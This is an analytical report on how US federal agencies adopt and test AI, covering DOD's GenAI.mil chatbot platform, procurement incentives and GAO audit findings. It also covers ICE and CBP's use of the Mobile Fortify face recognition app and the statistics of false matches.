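The armed services already had chatbots. The Air Force developed NIPRGPT, a tool similar to ChatGPT and named after DOD's unclassified network, with the non-profit Wright Brothers Institute. The Army had CamoGPT, and some staff used AskSage. Users could assemble their own sets of documents for these chatbots to consult before answering.

In mid-2025 DOD turned to the companies with the most capable models. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, CDAO signed its first agreement, with OpenAI, in June and others with xAI, Google and Anthropic within weeks, though GAO dates all four to July. Each was worth up to $200 million. They were other transaction agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. Officials can sign them faster, but have to decide which protections to include,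 such as clauses for checking a contractor's costs.

DOD opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Google's Gemini. When staff logged in that morning, they saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and people in one senior Army official's office wondered if hackers had sent it. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quotes a memo Hegseth issued the same day, which said he expected everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Sources told DefenseScoop that DOD had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

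By early February 2026, every service except the Coast Guard, which belongs to DHS, had made GenAI.mil its standard platform in place of older systems, and the Navy had ordered its commands to move by 30 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to close NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, 22 days after GenAI.mil opened. A defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the new platform could do less than the old one. The schedule left little time to test that complaint by trying both on the same tasks.

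OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026. DOD had also planned to add Claude, until it fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on how customers may use its models.

### What the user figures count

Officials have given several figures for the platform's growth, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | about 80,000 | People in DOD using any generative AI |
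| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day", according to DOD's chief technology officer |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil |
| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | People who seem to use it nearly every day |
| 24 September 2026 (reported) | over 2 million | Users in a single week |

Mazol explains in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) that the 80,000 were people using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly through tools DOD had built itself, though news reports often describe them as the platform's first users. So the rise to 1.7 million partly reflects a switch from scattered tools to a single one.

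The June figure, from chief technology officer Emil Michael, is hard to reconcile with Mazol's estimate three months later that only about half a million people used the platform almost daily. Michael probably gave the total number of people who had ever logged in. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the last figure to a top DOD official. That figure exceeds the total Mazol had given two days earlier, so the officials must have been counting differently or using data from different dates. Mazol's half a million is the most useful figure for judging how much people rely on the chatbots, and it is already about a sixth of the workforce.

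### What officials say the platform achieves

Officials describe the benefits mainly as time saved. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Michael said staff could write an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 by loading the source papers into a chatbot. DOD told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

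Some junior staff agree. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that the chatbot had covered points in his company's standard procedures that he had not thought of, but he stressed that users must check its output. Saving time on paperwork is a benefit even when the draft needs correcting. If a careful check of Michael's report took 40 hours, the whole job would still take less than a quarter of the original time.

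GenAI.mil may also be safer than the public chatbots that some personnel had been using for the same tasks. One official worried that sensitive information was leaking to companies through that use. On GenAI.mil, data stay in a government environment, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that the company will not use them to train its public models. This is a strong argument for the platform because it does not depend on how accurate the chatbots are.

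The time savings are harder to assess because the figures come from officials who run or promote the platform, and they do not show whether the faster documents were as good. DOD could test this by having reviewers count the errors in a mixture of orders written with and without the chatbot, without telling them which was which. The savings also depend on users checking the output, and few have had training. Michael said that 50,000 people, about 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed, had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list.

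### What DOD is known to have tested

Almost all the public evidence of testing before release is about security. A former defence official who took part described the process in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DOD's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Staff also have to find enough computing power, keep track of users' security conditions and anticipate what users will ask for.

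These checks can take a long time. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July, but it arrived on 31 August. All three companies' products have cleared Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. That standard concerns who can get at the data, so a chatbot can meet it and still misquote a regulation.

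The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) claims, without giving figures, that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning false statements that the model makes up. But an anonymous defence official told DefenseScoop they believed that Gemini drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could turn the feature off, but untrained users would not know to look for the setting.

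Testers could settle this by asking Gemini 500 questions with known answers, once with the web feature on and once with it off, and comparing the error rates. They should take the questions from real DOD work, since a feature that helps with general knowledge could make answers worse when the correct one is in a military manual.

DOD may have run such tests privately. But Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, found in June that the department had disclosed no error rates, accuracy measures or other assessment of quality. The people who would design the tests also lacked an established method, because DOT&E had left generative AI out of its manual on testing AI.

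Even less is public about testing on classified networks. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that on 1 May 2026 DOD announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on these networks. Mazol has said that frontier models will reach the secret and top-secret networks and the most restricted programmes. Breaking Defense calls clearance for classified data "a much higher hurdle", but that clearance is also a judgement about security. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models in combat, for which DOD is testing other tools. A planner on a secret network could still use a chatbot's summary of enemy positions, so undetected errors could have worse consequences there than in a performance review.

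### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI adoption plans in a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

The 30-day rule is one of several orders to CDAO. Hegseth told the office to arrange with vendors a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order requires DOD to be able to deploy a model in that time but leaves open whether it must. The rule makes sense because AI models improve quickly, so an agency that takes a year to approve one gives its staff a tool that makes more mistakes than the version they can use at home. ChatGPT took almost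 seven months to reach GenAI.mil, but that included building a new environment, and replacing an approved model with its successor should be faster.

Hegseth also specified what officials should measure. CDAO must report monthly on "deployment velocity" and on cycle time, meaning how long it takes to develop and update a system. It must rank AI projects across DOD by speed and impact, and create metrics for both usage and "mission impact". DOD will rely mainly on the usage and impact metrics to decide which projects get more resources and which to drop. The memo does not require officials to measure error rates, although a good metric of mission impact might include them.

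The strategy's effect on testing is partly unclear because one sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth wrote that DOD must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may have meant that DOD should remove obstacles to testing, or that testing is one of the obstacles. The words "other policies that inhibit" favour the second reading. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board cannot waive Congress's rules on operational tests of major weapons, but it can apparently waive DOT&E's manual on testing AI, which is department policy.

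Some of the orders could strengthen evaluation. Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", and he wanted criteria for robust experiments with AI. Every component had to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent within 60 days. He ordered the benchmarks because he objected to models with "ideological tuning", so a model could do well on them and still be bad at logistics. The hiring plans could help more if components used them to recruit testers as well as developers.

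Another order required that, within 180 days, every DOD contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its contractual restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. DOD replied that it would decide how to use what it bought within the law, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In late August a federal judge ruled that the designation was unlawful. DOD's position is principled, since a company is not accountable to voters for military decisions. But some vendors' restrictions may reflect doubts about whether a model is reliable enough for a task, and a buyer that removes those restrictions needs its own tests to replace the vendor's judgement.

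### Why rewarding adoption can reduce testing

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding one task can harm another. They considered a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If working harder on one task makes the other more tiring, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

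Suppose an office spends *a* hours a week on adoption and *e* hours on evaluation. The staff care about doing their job well and value an hour of either at 30 points. The strain of the work, in the same points, is ½(*a*² + *e*² + *ae*), where the last term makes each task harder the more they do of the other. Leaders then offer a reward of *r* points for each hour of adoption. The staff will add hours to each task until the next one is not worth the strain, which gives two equations:

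*a* + *e*/2 = 30 + *r*

*e* + *a*/2 = 30

The solution is *a* = 20 + 4*r*/3 and *e* = 20 − 2*r*/3.

| Reward for adoption (*r*) | Hours on adoption | Hours on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 |

Nobody in this example has told the staff to test less, and they value testing as much as before. The office also does more work in total, so the reward looks like a success to leaders who see only the adoption figures. The result may even be good if the software is a spelling aid, but it is bad if the software makes mistakes that users cannot see.

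Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only what is easy to measure. They also proposed giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, but CDAO as a whole is responsible for both.

DOD's promise of resources to projects with good metrics works much like paying officials per user would. How much this discourages testing depends on what CDAO counts as mission impact. If errors reduce a project's score, its managers have a reason to look for them. But the platform's servers can log usage every day, while somebody has to define mission impact and collect data on it, so usage is likely to dominate the metrics. Officials' public statements fit this prediction. In June the Department of War (2026) reported 1.6 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are chatbots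 that staff have set up for particular tasks. Internal reports may contain more than these announcements.

### How many testers the 30-day rule would need

Testing every new model would not require a large organisation. Suppose the vendors on GenAI.mil together release 16 models a year, and each takes five testers six weeks to evaluate. That is 16 × 6 × 5 = 480 person-weeks a year, so DOD would need ten testers working 48 weeks each. These numbers are illustrative, but doubling the number of models, the testers per model or the weeks per evaluation would still require only 20 people. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, ten testers would cost $2.5 million a year, about 0.3% of the combined $800 million ceiling on the 2025 agreements.

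The Responsible AI Division also has ten authorised posts, but it had filled only three by February and has other work to do. DOD would therefore have to hire a new team or ask an outside body to do the testing.

Time is a harder constraint than money. A six-week test would end 12 days after the 30-day deadline. Seven testers could do the same work in 30 days if it divided neatly, but DOD would have no time left to act on a bad result. Testers could write and automate most of the questions before a model comes out, and vendors could give them early access. DOD could also release a new model to a few thousand users first and keep everyone else on the old one until the tests were finished. Any of these methods would make the 30-day rule compatible with proper evaluation.

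The sum covers only the underlying models. By April, DOD staff had created more than 100,000 agents. Ten testers who each examined one agent every working day would test about 2,400 a year, or 2.4% of them. DOD would have to test a sample, starting with the agents that do the most consequential work.

### When the vendor proposes the purchase

Much of the pressure to adopt AI comes from outside the agencies. GAO distinguishes agency-directed purchases from vendor-driven ones. In the first, officials identify a need, write requirements and compare offers. FEMA did much of this when it looked for a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters. In the second, a company introduces a capability that the agency has not specified.

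The clearest example in GAO's 2026 review involved the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buyer. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, which came with a customer service chatbot. Officials told the auditors that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra without being asked. GAO did not report that the chatbot worked badly, but GSA, much like the early buyers of Maven, had no requirement to test it against.

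GAO sees advantages in both approaches. An agency that plans its purchase can include terms on data, testing and performance in the contract, but the process is slow. A vendor can deliver new features much faster, but without such terms the agency risks unexpected costs and "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

Low introductory prices make a vendor's offer hard to refuse. In August 2025 GSA announced government-wide agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1, and Google charged 47 cents, for a limited period. A manager who spends $1 has little reason to write requirements or commission a test that would cost $100,000. By the time the offer ends, staff may have built their work around the product, and the agency will have to negotiate the real price without having measured the product's value.

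AI can be very expensive at ordinary prices. The Army wanted AI to help the crews of its planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets, and received proposals for licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. The Army rejected the price and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. It could refuse because it did not yet depend on the product.

Agencies also usually buy AI as a service that the vendor keeps changing. Most of the contracts in GAO's detailed reviews were for services, and officials running some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the vendor's service mattered more than the algorithm. An agency gets improvements without a new purchase, but test results apply only to the version tested. The models are also mostly proprietary. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI to the military, told DefenseScoop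 that users of most commercial systems cannot find out what data went into them. His company competes with those vendors, but he is right.

All this would matter less if users could tell a good system from a bad one by using it. Buyers can judge some qualities of a product beforehand, such as the colour of a chair, and others by experience, such as the taste of a meal. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) added "credence" qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use. For example, someone who has had their appendix removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

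A chatbot user can see at once that a letter has the right tone, but if the chatbot summarises 300 pages and leaves out the most important one, the user will not know without reading all 300. A company that depends on renewals therefore has the strongest reason to improve what users notice, such as speed and fluency. Competition between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on one platform helps with those qualities but does much less for qualities that users can't easily check. One official told Nextgov that staff could pick whichever model they preferred for a task, but preference is a poor guide to accuracy.

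Darby and Karni were particularly interested in businesses that both diagnose a problem and sell the solution, such as a garage that tells a driver what needs repairing. A vendor is in the same position when it suggests a use for AI and supplies the evidence that its product works. An agency with evaluation capacity can run its own tests, just as the driver can ask an independent mechanic. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) examined a military system called Donovan and reported that it lacked the ability to reason about calculations and geography. Those are serious weaknesses in a tool for planning operations, but an officer who asked it only to draft memos might never have noticed them. The paper also warned against using the technology too little.

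### The problems GAO found across agencies

The auditors asked officials what had gone wrong with AI purchases and grouped the most frequent answers into six areas. They did not try to measure how common vendor-driven buying is.

| Problem area | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | A DHS cybersecurity team had trouble getting data scientists, which delayed its purchase |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share a damage-assessment model's results with state partners because it had not secured the rights |
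| Slow procurement | VA leaders said a contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new |
| Requirements and contract terms | VA's standard security wording was too old to protect veterans' data in an AI system |
| Testing before and after purchase | Officials were unsure which methods suited such varied and complex systems |
| Prices and total cost | The Army received the XM-30 licensing proposals |

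Several of these problems reinforce one another. An agency without experts struggles to write requirements, and an agency that needs two years to award a contract is tempted to use an existing one that has no terms for testing. These examples come from officials' own accounts, and officials may find it easier to blame slow procurement than their own planning. But slow procurement also supports Hegseth's complaint that DOD's processes are too slow for AI.

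Agencies could have learned from each other's mistakes if they had written them down. FEMA staff told the vendor that its damage-assessment model had difficulty with different types of housing, but they did not record the problem. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weakness. DHS had retired the system by February 2026. Officials from all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

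The four agencies that agreed to start recording lessons made different commitments. DHS promised to update its procurement guide by 31 July 2026, and VA set a target of 1 August. DOD agreed in a single published sentence, without giving a plan or a date.

### A civilian platform that tests before it commits

GSA, which had accepted the unrequested chatbot, also runs the best example of a more careful approach. Its USAi platform gives civilian agencies access to several companies' generative AI models, much as GenAI.mil does for DOD. Before awarding multiyear contracts, GSA is testing the models for reliability and repeating the tests over time to see how performance changes. Officials told GAO that they need the results to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

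GSA also chose to pay for use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it did not expect most of them to use the chatbots heavily. Simple requests cost less than complex ones. Extra use raises the bill, so managers have a reason to ask whether it is worthwhile. GSA also reused contract terms that had worked in earlier purchases and limited vendors' access to what users type.

GAO did not publish the test results, so it is unclear how demanding the tests are or whether GSA has ever rejected a model because of them. General reliability tests may also miss errors that arise in a particular agency's work. Even so, USAi shows that a government office can offer several commercial chatbots, keep up with new versions and test them.

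Budget pressure may lead DOD to the same approach. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", meaning the computing power to run it. To reduce costs, he wanted DOD to choose models more deliberately, so that they were "fit for purpose" and the right size for each job. To know whether a smaller, cheaper model is good enough for a task, his office would have to measure how well each model does it.

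## Face recognition in US immigration enforcement

Two DHS agencies use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to run face recognition searches on strangers: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the border. Officers may act on a result within minutes, and the person who suffers if it is wrong does not work for the agency. By contrast, a DOD employee who gets a bad summary from a chatbot may still catch the mistake before it harms anyone.

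### What Mobile Fortify searches

ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, according to DHS. The public learned of it on 26 June, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. One email told staff of ICE's deportation branch to use the app on anyone they could not identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Until then, CBP had used this kind of technology mainly at airports and other official entry points.

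An officer uses ICE's Mobile Fortify app to photograph a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the image to CBP's matching systems, which compare it with government records. The Japanese company NEC supplies the face-matching software, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites reporting by 404 Media that the software searches a gallery of 200 million stored images.

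Officers have used ICE and CBP's face-recognition app more than 100,000 times, according to an estimate reported by Wired and repeated in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. They used it throughout a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, 2026). ICE does not let people decline a scan, and it keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

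ICE also wants local police to use face recognition. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that potentially more than a thousand agencies would get an app that checks a person's immigration status. If a thousand agencies each ran two searches a week, that would add about 100,000 searches a year. *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* (Biometric Update) reported that ICE's privacy office judged its existing paperwork enough to cover the app for three years.

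### Why a search of 200 million images finds the wrong people

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, the software makes a single comparison to check whether someone is who they claim to be. In one-to-many search, it compares one photo with every image in a gallery to identify the person in it.

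The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly scores as a match. A rate of one in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone. But if an officer scans someone who is not in the gallery of 200 million images, the software makes 200 million comparisons between different people, and the expected number of false matches is 200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 200.

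More generally, searching a gallery of *N* images at a false match rate of *f* produces an average of *Nf* false matches. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about 1 − e^(−*Nf*). The table gives the results for 200 million images.

| False match rate per comparison | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 86% |
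| 1 in 1 billion | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 20 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

These figures are approximate because they use the same false match rate for every pair of people, although relatives match each other more often than strangers do. Some people also have several images in the gallery, so 200 false matches might point to fewer than 200 people.

Face recognition is much harder to use on the street than in an airport because the gallery is larger. If an airport system compares a traveller with photos of the 300 passengers booked on a flight, a false match rate of one in a million produces a false match in about one search in 3,300. The same software at the same threshold produces about 200 false matches in every search of the full gallery.

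An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more people who are in the gallery, especially when the new photo is blurred or badly lit. The operator can also show officers only the best-scoring candidate. That candidate will usually be the right one if the person is in the gallery and the photo is good, but will always be wrong if the person is not in the gallery. An officer who sees the name does not know which case applies, so the name is a lead to check against documents, fingerprints or other evidence.

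According to a statement quoted in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, ICE officials called an apparent face recognition match a "definitive" determination of a person's status and said an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. This is a second-hand account, and it does not show how often officers disregard birth certificates.

### Known errors and lawsuits

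The clearest documented error involves a person known as MJMA. According to the Wikipedia article *Mobile Fortify*, the app gave two entirely different names for MJMA, and the Innovation Law Lab, which represents MJMA, says both were wrong. This error is unusually easy to establish because the names differed, so at least one had to be wrong. Officers could check for such errors by scanning the same person twice, though matching results would not prove that the name was right.

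One case is not enough to calculate an error rate. If 1% of 100,000 searches had returned the wrong person, there would be about 1,000 such cases, and at 0.01% there would be ten. The public has no way to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Errors by local police are better documented, though they involve other databases and often other software. In Jacksonville, Florida, officers treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and arrested the wrong people (McConvey 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail after a face recognition lead, until bank records helped clear her. Police acknowledged errors in the investigation, and she is seeking $10 million (Lacsina, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*).

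Courts helped expose these mistakes. Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer get one at public expense, and prosecutors have to prove who committed the crime. The government does not generally provide lawyers to people it is trying to deport. MJMA had lawyers from a non-profit group, but someone without a lawyer might find it much harder to show that an officer relied on a false match. The small number of known immigration cases is therefore weak evidence that the app is accurate.

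Other lawsuits challenge what DHS does after identifying people. Three observers of immigration operations sued on 24 July 2026, alleging that DHS had illegally recorded them and then revoked their status in its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). Court records from a case in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's border screening (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026). More accurate software would not settle these complaints, because DHS could identify an observer correctly and still have no lawful reason to punish them.

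### What DHS recorded about testing

In January 2026 DHS published an inventory of 238 AI uses, 86 of them in law enforcement (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026). Thirty involved face recognition, according to MeriTalk. ICE had almost doubled its list of AI uses since July 2025, and it had plenty of money to continue because the 2025 reconciliation act gave the agency $75 billion (Senator Kaine's office, *Warner, Kaine Demand Investigation into DHS Use of Surveillance Technology*).

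DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so OMB's strictest rules applied. Yet eight months after ICE began using the app, the agency had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It was still developing ways to monitor for harm, had no adequate fail-safe, and offered no appeal to people who wanted to contest a result (FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)). ICE had not yet missed OMB's compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, but it had used the app on the public for months without these protections.

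DHS missed that deadline for publishing evidence of compliance. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that the department had filled in most of the missing sections for high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology asked what had happened to those systems between April and July, since OMB had told agencies to stop using any that did not comply.

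The updated entry for Mobile Fortify contains little information about accuracy. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, because CBP operates them. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results or performance rate.

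CBP may have tested the models, but ICE would still need to test its own use of them, with its own officers and kinds of photos. ICE does not need to own the software to do this, because M-25-21 sets out ways to test a system whose code an agency cannot see.

EPIC pointed out in November 2025 that ICE had also not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although an earlier DHS screening document had called for one. Wired reported that DHS approved the app only after abandoning its own privacy rules.

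DHS did not respond when FedScoop asked about either version of the inventory. In the inventory, DHS cites faster identification as the app's benefit. That could help some of the people officers stop, because a correct match might end a detention that would otherwise last hours. A fair evaluation would compare the app with the methods officers used before, such as asking questions and inspecting documents, which also led to mistakes. DHS has published no error rate for the app or for those earlier methods.

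Other systems were exempt from the strict rules. OMB presumes that most law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but agencies can decide otherwise if the output is not a principal basis for decisions. As of January, DHS had done this for 46 active uses and classed 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records for ICE's deportation officers. DHS reasoned that officers review the addresses before acting. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. A review protects people only if the reviewer can spot a wrong output, which for an address might mean checking that the right person lives there before officers arrive.

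### Why the government's own face tests do not cover the street

The US government is unusually good at testing face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has run public evaluations of it for decades. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on large sets of government photos that the companies cannot see. For one-to-many search, in which the software looks for one face in a database of many, NIST measures how often it misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who is not. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own biometric test facility in Maryland, where volunteers walk through mock checkpoints and testers measure how well the equipment captures and matches their faces.

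In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. Differences of this size would matter a great deal in a large gallery, because the average number of false matches rises in proportion to the false match rate. One of NEC's algorithms was among the most accurate in that study, which counts in Mobile Fortify's favour. EconoTimes notes that OMB's 2025 rules omit an explicit 2024 requirement to check for differences in performance between groups.

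None of this shows how well Mobile Fortify works in the field. Many of NIST's photos come from visa applications, border posts and police bookings, where the subject faces a fixed camera. An officer with a phone may photograph someone who is moving, looking away or standing in poor light. The DHS facility comes closer to real use, but a checkpoint is still a controlled setting with cooperative travellers.

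Responsibility is also divided. NEC supplies the software, NIST tests the algorithms that companies choose to send it, CBP runs the matching systems, and ICE's officers take the photos and make the arrests. Each can say that another organization is responsible for part of the process. NIST publishes results but cannot order a police or immigration agency to test anything. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, sees a similar danger in a new DHS policy of sharing AI models between its agencies. He told Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that one agency could adopt a model that another had tested and reviewed for a different mission. Mobile Fortify is already an example, since it brought technology from entry points onto the street.

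A field test would not be expensive. DHS could recruit 300 volunteers who are not in the gallery and have officers scan them outdoors with ordinary phones. If the app returned no names, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such scans produce a false identification. If it returned 30 names, officers would know not to treat a match as definitive. A second group of volunteers who are in the gallery would show how often the app misses people or gives them the wrong name. Staff at the Maryland facility already know how to recruit volunteers and record the results.

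Officers normally take fingerprints when they book someone into detention, so ICE could also check whether the prints lead to the same record as the earlier face match. This would reveal false matches among the people ICE arrested whose fingerprints were already on file. It would not reveal errors involving people whom officers released, so ICE would also need the volunteer test.

### Errors that other people pay for

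ICE has little incentive to run these tests because most of the harm from a false match falls on others. Economists call this an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river and the towns downstream have to pay for clean water.

Suppose officers make 100,000 searches, 1% of which produce a wrong name, and each wrong name costs the person $3,000 in lost wages and legal fees, for a total of $3 million. Checking each result for an extra ten minutes, at $60 for an hour of an officer's time, would cost $1 million. If the check caught every error, ICE would pay the $1 million and other people would save the $3 million, so ICE would skip the check if it considered only its own budget. These numbers are invented, and they leave out harm that is hard to price, such as a night in a cell.

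Successful lawsuits and bad publicity shift some of the burden of a wrong match back to the government, but they work slowly and depend on somebody discovering the mistake. When an office doesn't count its wrong matches, plaintiffs and journalists have less evidence to find.

In January 2026 NBC News reported that an error in an AI tool ICE used to screen résumés had sent recruits to ICE offices without training. Like a false face match, the error misclassified people, but its effects appeared inside the agency. Untrained recruits would be working beside officers and supervisors who could notice the problem, and ICE would have to train them or accept the risk of sending them out untrained. The managers who could fix the tool therefore had a direct interest in doing so. Even so, the error came to light only after it had affected recruits' postings, not through a test.

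The January inventory also included an AI tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score the résumés of ICE applicants. ICE began using it that month, before testing was finished. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the tool that caused the error. By July ICE had retired it without publishing a reason. If ICE did so because of what happened to the recruits, that would fit the idea that agencies correct errors that affect them directly, but ICE may equally have had other reasons, such as criticism of bias in hiring software.

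### What auditors have examined

Auditors have found weak controls on AI and face recognition at law enforcement agencies for years. In September 2023, GAO reported on seven agencies in DHS and the Justice Department that used outside face search services. All seven started without requiring staff to take face recognition training, and they made about 60,000 searches before any such requirement was in place. Training matters because a person has to decide whether a candidate is the person in the photo.

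A December 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general described trouble at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration in hiring people with AI skills and identifying AI in commercial products. A year later, the FBI had doubled its number of AI uses, and Justice Department agencies had still not finished the assessments that the Office of Management and Budget requires, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

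The DHS inspector general's January 2025 audit of AI governance called for the department to carry out its AI strategy better, strengthen oversight and report more transparently (Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*). EconoTimes reports that an inspector general's audit also found 66 AI uses that DHS had left off its public inventory without a formal justification. New America calculated in 2025 that only 16% of the contractor-bought uses in the inventory came with information on performance metrics (*DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*).

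DHS has since improved its AI inventory. GAO recommended in December 2023 that DHS complete it, and still found gaps in the next version. In February 2026 GAO found that the latest inventory contained the required information. But that finding covers only whether DHS filled in the fields. An entry such as ICE's statement that its monitoring is sufficient counts as complete even if nobody outside the agency can check it. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the inventory has too little detail for the public to judge the risks of particular systems.

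The audits that DHS's inspector general has opened or published in 2026 mostly concern data handling. On 4 February, after two senators asked for an investigation, the office announced an audit of how DHS collects, shares and protects biometric data in immigration enforcement, and whether it follows the law (DHS OIG (2026)). The stated objective does not include accuracy. An audit of TSA's face recognition found that a vendor could extract images of passengers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge (Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*). Leaked images can do serious harm, but protecting them does not prevent false matches.

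DHS has weakened some of its internal checks. According to GAO (2026), it decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that oversaw its major purchases, then restored at least part of that office in May 2026. A new AI directive took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson reported that it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman objected that the officer can grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an end date.

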